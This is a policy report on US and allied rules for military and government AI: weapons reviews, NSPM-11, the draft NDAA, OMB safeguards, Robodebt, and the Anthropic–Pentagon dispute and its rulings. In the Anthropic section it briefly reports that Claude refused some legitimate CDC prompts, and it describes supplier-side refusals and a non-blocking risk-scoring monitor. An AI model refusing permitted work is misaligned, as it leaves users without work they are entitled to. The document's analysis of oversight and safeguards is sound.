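The directive's waiver does not cover the legal review of a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires more than 170 states to carry out this review, and the United States does so by choice. Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon usually write the opinion. They consider the weapon's normal expected use and ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.

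Researchers have usually counted only about 20 states that carry out such reviews systematically. The real number may be higher, because many governments keep their reviews secret. Secrecy also means that a foreign government can rarely tell whether a review was careful or just a formality, which weakens the argument that existing law is enough to regulate autonomous weapons.

Software makes these reviews harder. A legal opinion on a rifle stays valid as long as the rifle's design doesn't change. But whether a drone that recognises its own targets is lawful depends partly on how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, and that rate can change with the training images, the landscape and the season. Engineers may retrain the model every few weeks because the enemy has changed its camouflage. If lawyers repeat the whole review each time, the updates arrive too late to be useful,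 but otherwise forces end up using a weapon that differs from the one the lawyers approved.

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after changes, and a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ "substantially" from what officials approved. The programme office usually first decides what is substantial, but it also has a delivery date to meet, which gives it a reason to avoid another review. Approving a range of changes in advance would be better. Lawyers could set the permitted target types, the places of use and a minimum test score, and review the weapon again only when an update falls outside those limits. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI medical devices agree such plans with it before they sell a product.

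Reviewers would also need to know what changed. A Department instruction that took effect in September 2026 should help. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that under the instruction, a person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. The instruction covers software quality in general, but a lawyer reviewing a weapon could use these records.

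### Testing, doctrine and training

The Department's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth cut its staff by about half in 2025, and the Department's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Decision-support software should get its own assessment under the fiscal 2026 act, but the Department has until June 2027 to write the framework and until January 2028 to apply it to major systems. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, "major" means at least 500 users a year, so a powerful targeting tool used by a small cell might escape assessment.

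Targeting doctrine covers how staffs find, check and approve targets. The Department revised it in April 2026, according to Bloomberg. American commanders have to follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else, in which case they can depart from it without a waiver. A change to the targeting manual can therefore affect daily work far more than an ethical principle does.

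Rules of engagement set out when forces may fire in a particular operation. A rule might allow attacks only on a vehicle that an officer has identified, or it might declare every vehicle of a certain type hostile. The second version leaves more of the decision to an autonomous weapon, even though neither the weapon nor the directive has changed. Because most of these rules are classified, outsiders usually learn about them after something has gone wrong.

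Poor training can undo the principles and orders it is meant to put into practice, as the Patriot accidents showed. An operator who has ten seconds to press an abort button exercises judgment only if training has included cases where the machine was wrong. Logs could be used afterwards to check whether the operator actually had those ten seconds.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. As far as is publicly known, the Department had not issued an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still in force.

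The words "human judgment" do not appear in the public text of NSPM-11, which mentions human oversight only in a complaint that rivals neglect it. The text requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person could meet that standard by watching a weapon and stepping in after its first mistake, but judgment over the use of force has to come before the weapon fires. The new directive may still keep the old phrase, and a classified annex that Trump also ordered may deal with weapons in more detail.

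Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "remain responsible and accountable". In context, this refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. For weapons, the memorandum relies on a general requirement that AI comply with applicable laws and policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability under the memorandum lies within the military chain of command rather than with external regulators.

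NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". A framework that accompanied NSM-25 prohibited agencies from removing people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Nineteen months after Biden signed NSM-25, Trump rescinded it "and associated guidance", which presumably includes that framework. The public text of NSPM-11 contains no rule on nuclear weapons.

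The Department has moved faster on buying autonomous weapons than on rewriting the rules for them. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date it would begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missiles by fiscal 2028.

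### What the Senate committee wants in law

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law on defence policy. The draft would turn the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and define more closely what human judgment involves. As the Arms Control Association describes it, autonomous weapons and military AI would have to:

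- allow operators to supervise them, with enough data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with the law of war, rules of engagement and Department policy.

The Department would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The independent test office, whose budget would shrink under the proposed cut, would have to ensure that systems work against an enemy who adapts. The same draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review. The organisation set up to field these weapons would then also test them, which would make the independent office more important.

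The committee's draft urges the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. But its requirement for supervision and termination could prove strict, because armies want autonomy partly so that a drone can keep going after jamming cuts its radio link. Read literally, the text would rule out a weapon like the drones at Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas. The Department would probably argue that a timer or a geographic limit is a method of termination, and the final wording would need to settle whether it is.

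The duty to keep records of target selection may be the most useful part of the draft, because investigators would at least have records to ask for after a strike. Congressional committees and the Department's inspector general could request them, but foreign investigators would have no right to see them.

The draft also prohibits the use of AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban would restore part of what Trump rescinded, but it covers only the final decision. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would also have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons.

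Hers was one of several rival bills, nearly all from Democrats. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced one, and Senator Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee mostly used a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced on 8 June, and added substantial parts of Kelly and Subramanyam's. The Republican majority accepted this text into its base draft. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, which may have been a concession to win the majority's acceptance.

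### What changes when a directive becomes a statute

A Secretary of Defense can replace a directive by signing a new one, but replacing a statute requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and the president, or enough votes in Congress to override a veto. If the rule were in a statute, officials could waive it only as far as the statute allowed, and Congress could withhold money from a programme that ignored it. Congress's own auditors could also measure the Department against a rule that the Department did not write.

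A statute would not make "appropriate levels of human judgment" any clearer than it is in a directive, so the specific duties matter more than the general one. Courts would probably not enforce the statute, since a foreign victim of a strike would struggle to get a hearing and the draft's rules mainly govern relations between Congress and the Department. A president might also claim that the law interferes with his powers as commander-in-chief. Presidents have said this for decades about the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long they can fight without approval from Congress, and judges have mostly declined to settle the dispute.

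The Department can also act where Congress has not legislated. According to the November memo on the new command, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. A statute on autonomous weapons would reduce that discretion, at least where its wording is specific.

The bill was not yet law in early December. The House passed its own version on 22 July, 216 to 212. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the committee's draft because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. House Republicans also moved to attach their version to a disputed bill on voter identification. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. On 29 November the bill was still on Congress's list for its last three weeks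 of work, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session* (2026).

If Congress doesn't finish the bills by 3 January 2027, they expire. That would delay the framework on autonomous weapons but might not prevent it. Democrats won both houses in November, and Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the committee based its text, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

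### The argument for speed

The Department's case against more procedure is that a slow army loses. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. When he announced the new command, he said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." The war in Ukraine is good evidence for his argument. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties. Both sides change their drone designs continually, so a year-long review could approve a drone that the enemy has already learned to jam.

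Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) responded to NSPM-11 a week later with a letter to Hegseth, warning that a rapid update of the directive could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what safeguards would apply if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. His point about the troops matters because it doesn't depend on sympathy for the enemy or foreign civilians. The three airmen who died in the Patriot accidents, for example, were all on the side that fired.

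The argument for speed is strongest for cheap drones, which need frequent updates and which an army can lose in large numbers. It is a weaker argument for dropping senior review, because the directive already exempts urgent defensive systems and allows waivers for urgent need. The Department also hasn't shown that review causes delays, because it hasn't published how long reviews take or which weapons they delayed. Some of the proposed safeguards would take little time. A drone can save a log while it flies, and a repository of near misses could speed up development by letting engineers in one service learn from another's failures.

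### Britain, NATO and China

The British equivalent is broader. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles and said it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". In November 2024 it turned the principles into instructions in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*. JSP 936 applies to all kinds of AI, including decision-support systems as well as weapons. Each part of the defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones upwards, in some cases to ministers.

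That closes the gap that leaves Maven without senior review in the United States. A weakness of the British approach is that it spreads responsibility across many organisations that assess their own projects. The ministry can also rewrite a JSP as easily as the Department of Defense can rewrite a directive. Britain must also review new weapons under Article 36, but does not normally publish the results.

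NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and mitigation of bias. NATO also set up a review board for data and AI, which began work on a certification standard in 2023. The alliance can apply the principles to systems it owns, but it owns few weapons. Most soldiers under NATO command follow their own country's orders on weapons, so the principles affect them only if their government issues a directive like Britain's JSP 936.

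China has published diplomatic positions on military AI rather than orders to its armed forces. In a 2021 paper it called on states to keep weapons under human control and to be prudent about military AI. A working paper it submitted to the CCW experts in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons are lethal, run without any human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once launched, strike indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, which appears to be the intended reading, almost no real weapon would. For example, a drone with a working abort command would not count as unacceptable, even if nobody ever used the command.

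Chinese forces may well have internal rules on who approves an autonomous weapon, but China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. Other governments therefore cannot tell which officials would have to approve a weapon, or whether they could waive the rules in a crisis.

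## Rules for civilian agencies and intelligence services

Civilian officials follow management rules, and in the United States many of these come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending. On 3 April 2025 OMB issued memoranda M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. Both replaced memoranda from the Biden administration but kept much of their structure.

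### What the budget office requires

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using it if they cannot reduce the risks enough. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to public services or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

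The memorandum's appendix, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) reproduces, lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include face matching by police, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter the country, detection of benefit fraud, and screening of job applicants. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact must explain why in writing.

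Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, it must test the system and assess its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review that assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, "when appropriate", give people a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or switch the systems off.

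Each agency has a chief AI officer who must both oversee compliance and promote the use of AI, duties that can conflict. The officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if applying it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small pilot projects are exempt if the officer certifies them.

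Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), they may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but not to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. The Department of Defense has to report waivers but doesn't have to submit an inventory. Intelligence agencies don't have to do either.

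M-25-22, which covers contracts, tells agencies to keep control of their data, avoid depending on a single vendor and prefer American products. Contracts also matter for the safeguards, because an agency may have no access to the code or data of a system it has bought. M-25-21 then lets the agency test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and checking the answers.

### How far agencies had complied

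Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, according to Government Executive (2026). The total number of uses was nearly 70 per cent higher than a year earlier, but part of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to list research projects, the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

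Brookings found that some of the required information on safeguards was missing for more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial register of agencies' own entries, lists only 16 uses with an appeal process. An agency may have a safeguard without reporting it, so these numbers are better evidence of poor reporting than of missing safeguards.

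Around the April deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. At least on paper, Veterans Affairs completed the safeguards for 90 deployed systems and took four others out of operation. The Department of Energy relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security (DHS), neither replied nor posted an update. DHS, which runs the face-recognition app Mobile Fortify, had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had been given a year's notice of the deadline.

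Agencies rarely used waivers. The one that FedScoop described was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which the Department of Energy didn't consider high-impact. The small number of waivers could mean that agencies are following the rules, but officials also have an easier way to avoid them, which is to decide that AI was not "a principal basis" for a decision. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Brookings also found 32 uses that agencies had flagged as risky under Biden's rules but no longer did, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. In over half of the 32 cases, the agency cited the "principal basis" test. Most uses that Brookings could trace from one year to the next kept their label.

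Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would cover many harmless tools, but OMB could exempt those by name. It already lists 20 everyday uses, such as sorting email, that agencies may report collectively.

The narrow test matters in hiring, for example. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But if software ranks 5,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the software's ranking alone decides the outcome for the other 4,950.

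MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the DHS chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, such as relying solely on AI output to arrest someone. A waiver must still comply with the law and government-wide policy, including M-25-21.

### The exemptions for national security

The OMB memoranda do not apply to AI in a "national security system". By statute, that term includes systems for intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information, but not routine administration such as payroll. European rules have similar gaps.

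| Rules | What they leave out | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | AI in national security systems; M-25-21 also exempts intelligence agencies from its high-impact safeguards | The Constitution, surveillance law, agencies' own policies |
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it | National law and human-rights law |
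| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | National defence; also national security, if a party so chooses | International law, including human-rights duties |

The word "exclusively" narrows the European exemption. If an intelligence service lends its software to the police for ordinary investigations, the AI Act covers that use. Outsiders would have trouble finding out about it, though, because the Act puts police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

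These exemptions depend on who uses a system and why, so the same software can be covered by the rules in one office and exempt in another. For example, DHS has to list and test Mobile Fortify, but M-25-21 would not require an American intelligence agency to do either if it used the same software to match the same faces, including those of American citizens.

Governments have a reason for some of this secrecy, since a published description of a surveillance tool may help its targets avoid it. But agencies can still test these tools without publishing the results, and inspectors with security clearance could check a classified inventory.

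### What NSPM-11 requires on surveillance and speech

The Biden administration had partly filled this gap with NSM-25, the national-security memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026. Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and required minimum safeguards for high-impact uses.

The White House's replacement, NSPM-11, forbids national-security agencies from using AI to "censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance ...". Any use of AI must be consistent with civil liberties, the Constitution and laws protecting the privacy of "American citizens". The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy on AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". That policy could bring back some of the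 tests.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington advocacy group, objects that agencies now have no framework for protecting these rights. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) adds that constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. This is legally correct, but the memorandum's wording may change little by itself, because a memorandum cannot take away constitutional rights.

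The first objection is more serious. A ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law, and much of the concern about AI is over surveillance that may be lawful. For example, American agencies buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts never had time to follow millions of people through such records, but software could. (This use of AI was one subject of the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Department of Defense.) A useful rule would have to specify which searches agencies may not run even on data they have obtained legally.

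### Who enforces the rules at home

Someone harmed by a federal agency cannot sue it just for ignoring M-25-21, which "does not create rights or obligations for the public", according to one of its footnotes. NSPM-11 has a similar clause, as presidential memoranda usually do. The person would have to rely on the Constitution or on a statute, such as the one that lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. A missing impact assessment might serve as evidence in such a case.

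Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have found some of the clearest breaches. In September 2026, the inspector general for tax administration reported on five high-impact systems that help the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data-quality tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data. Under M-25-21, the IRS should have stopped using any noncompliant system in April, but it agreed to finish the assessments by November. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that another inspector general told the Small Business Administration that it needed an AI governance board and better classification of high-impact uses. The agency had identified no high-impact uses in its inventory.

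Inspectors general can publish findings and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to switch off a system. They also have little job security. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, depends on those agencies for records. It tried to find out what access six agencies had given to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* that the auditors could not establish the full extent of the access or whether DOGE had followed security rules, and that two agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. According to Brookings, the AI inventories don't cover DOGE's use of AI, so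 they are no substitute for agency records.

Congress can demand documents from contractors as well as agencies. This matters for AI because contractors worked on 72 per cent of the deployed systems for which agencies gave details. But on 20 November 2026, Trump ordered contractors to tell the White House immediately about such requests and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged, according to a client alert listed with Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

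Some evidence may also be lost before anyone asks for it. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The output may become a record if an agency relies on it for a decision, but agencies may destroy some of these records once they no longer need them.

### How Australians stopped Robodebt

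In 2015, the Australian government began using an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to look for overpaid welfare. Officials were warned about the system for years, but the government stopped using it only after a court case. Robodebt divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

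Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then studied and received benefits for the next six. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing, and calculate a debt she did not owe. She would then have to disprove it, often with payslips several years old. The government claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and collected about A$751 million.

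Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that such averaging was inconsistent with the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against it in several cases. The government did not appeal or change the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the scheme's fairness that year but did not settle whether it was legal.

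Victoria Legal Aid then brought two test cases. In the first, the government cancelled the claimant's debt before the court could rule on the method. In the second, in November 2019, the government conceded that Deanna Amato's debt was unlawful, and the Federal Court made a declaration to that effect. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and later refunded the money. A class action added A$112 million in 2021, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

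Codes played almost no part in stopping Robodebt. Australia's 2004 guidance on automated decisions was not binding, and investigators applied the public service's binding Code of Conduct only afterwards. In 2024 they found that 12 current and former officials had breached it 97 times. The service could no longer punish two of them, both former department heads, because they had left. M-25-21 would probably not have helped either. Robodebt did little more than divide and subtract, and M-25-21's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

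Civil-society groups went to court and stopped the Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined official databases to flag people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government kept the risk model secret. The groups could sue without finding a client whom SyRI had wrongly accused.

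### Secret programmes and victims abroad

American courts have been much stricter about who can challenge secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a law on foreign surveillance. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by 5 votes to 4 because they could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. They had little chance of showing this because the list of targets was secret. Amato could sue because the government had sent her a bill, but someone whom an AI system flags in intercepted messages would usually face the same problem as the plaintiffs in *Clapper*.

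Britain has a partial solution. People who suspect that an intelligence service has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can examine secret files that the complainant never sees. If the complaint fails, the tribunal normally doesn't reveal whether there was any surveillance.

Victims of military action abroad have even less chance in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to hear a case brought by the family of two Yemeni men killed in an American drone strike, because it considered the decision to strike a political question that judges could not review. American courts would probably refuse a case from the families of the children killed at Minab for the same reason. The UN mission that investigated the Minab strike cannot order compensation.

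## Suppliers' conditions of use and company pledges

A company that sells AI to an intelligence service can set limits on its use as a condition of sale, even where no court would hear a complaint about that use. To enforce those limits, the company has to find out when the customer breaks them and be willing to lose the business. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic lost its contracts with the Department of Defense over two such limits. Court records from the lawsuits that followed show how little a supplier can see of what the military does with its software.

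### What a supplier can limit and what it can see

Conditions of use are limits in a supplier's policy or contract on what a customer may do with its AI. The supplier can enforce them by training the model to refuse certain requests, by running a filter alongside it, or by declining to sell the customer the next version. Once a model runs on a classified network, the supplier learns very little from most of these methods about how the customer uses it.

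| Method | What it can do | What the supplier can detect on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Binds customers who accept it | Nothing |
| Contract term | Lets the supplier claim a breach or end the contract | Only what the customer or someone else reports |
| Refusals trained into the model | Block some requests, including legitimate ones | Nothing, unless users complain |
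| Live filter | Blocks a request, if the customer's version allows it | Nothing, if only the customer can read the alerts |
| Refusal to renew | Ends future supply, though a delivered model still works | Nothing |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. With ordinary customers, Anthropic can detect harmful use of its model Claude as it happens, and sometimes block it. Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. Anthropic also cannot change or shut down a model it has delivered. To alter Claude Gov, it has to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Anthropic's lawyer had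 made much the same point at a hearing in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

So Anthropic's limits on military use depended entirely on the contract, and Anthropic could not discover a breach by itself. The court record has two examples of how it heard about government use of Claude anyway. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some legitimate prompts. Anthropic heard about this and fixed it. In the other case, an Anthropic executive asked a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. The reason for the executive's concern is not in the record, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the Department that the company had no objection. Business partners can tell a supplier something about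 how its model is used, but they may not know how soldiers use it, and they have their own contracts to protect.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than its terms for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

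In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other suppliers by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

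Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners. He said he might instead obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

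At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March that called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation a day later. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

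### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Department's main argument is that a software company's unelected managers should not be able to forbid lawful military uses of its products. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that limit him. If the managers could forbid a lawful use, they would share in military decisions without having to answer for defeats or soldiers' deaths. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations.

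As an example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had offered at a meeting in December 2025 to allow exceptions to one of the limits, but that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. No commander could plan an operation around such a call. The court found no other evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations.

The Department also argued that it needs dependable tools. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, agrees. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on. Vague limits add to the uncertainty. No one has settled how many people's records an analyst can search before the search becomes "mass" surveillance, so a cautious officer might avoid the tool altogether.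 Government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to evaluate as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If testing cannot show whether a model is safe to rely on, the Department has to trust the company that trained it.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, share this concern but take no side in the dispute. They point out that a supplier can influence an army without ill will, by updating a model, raising its price or withdrawing it. Officers may also gradually adapt their work to what the model will do. Wei and Shu suggest that armed forces make models easy to replace and keep the rules, logs and final approval in software that the state controls. Their paper is conceptual and does not test this design, but it would deal with much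 of the Department's problem without banning any supplier.

Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions. Amodei's case was mostly about what Claude could do safely. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Anthropic thought Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He said the company had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

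The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The disagreement was larger than this suggests, because "lawful" uses include buying Americans' location records and using any autonomous weapon that passes review under Directive 3000.09. The Department also writes that directive, so under an "all lawful uses" clause it could widen what the contract permits by changing its own policy.

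The Department is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. Anthropic chose its two limits without a public vote, they covered only one supplier's product, and another company could choose worse ones. These are good reasons to buy from another supplier, or for Congress to write the limits, as some senators have proposed, but they don't justify barring a defence contractor from buying Claude for its civilian work.

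### What the California court decided

The Department had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order and one of the two designations. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* did not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means.

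Lin's final judgment of 27 August went largely Anthropic's way. She ruled that:

- the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment;
- it had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process;
- Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and the law did not authorise a ban on contractors' unrelated business with it.

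Lin relied largely on the government's own words in assessing retaliation. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had complained in his memo of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government's lawyers no longer claimed that the company had a back door into deployed models. Officials were meanwhile talking with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

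The ruling also covered other agencies. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic won against eight that had stopped using its products, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five, including NASA and Veterans Affairs, where the record showed no final decision. Lin also rejected a separate claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

Under Lin's decision, the government may choose another supplier, but it may not punish Anthropic as it did. The First Amendment ruling concerns what Anthropic said in public, so a company that quietly refused the same terms would have to rely on due process and the wording of procurement law. Lin did not have to decide whether the two disputed uses are legal, or what would happen if the Department signed a contract limiting them and then broke it.

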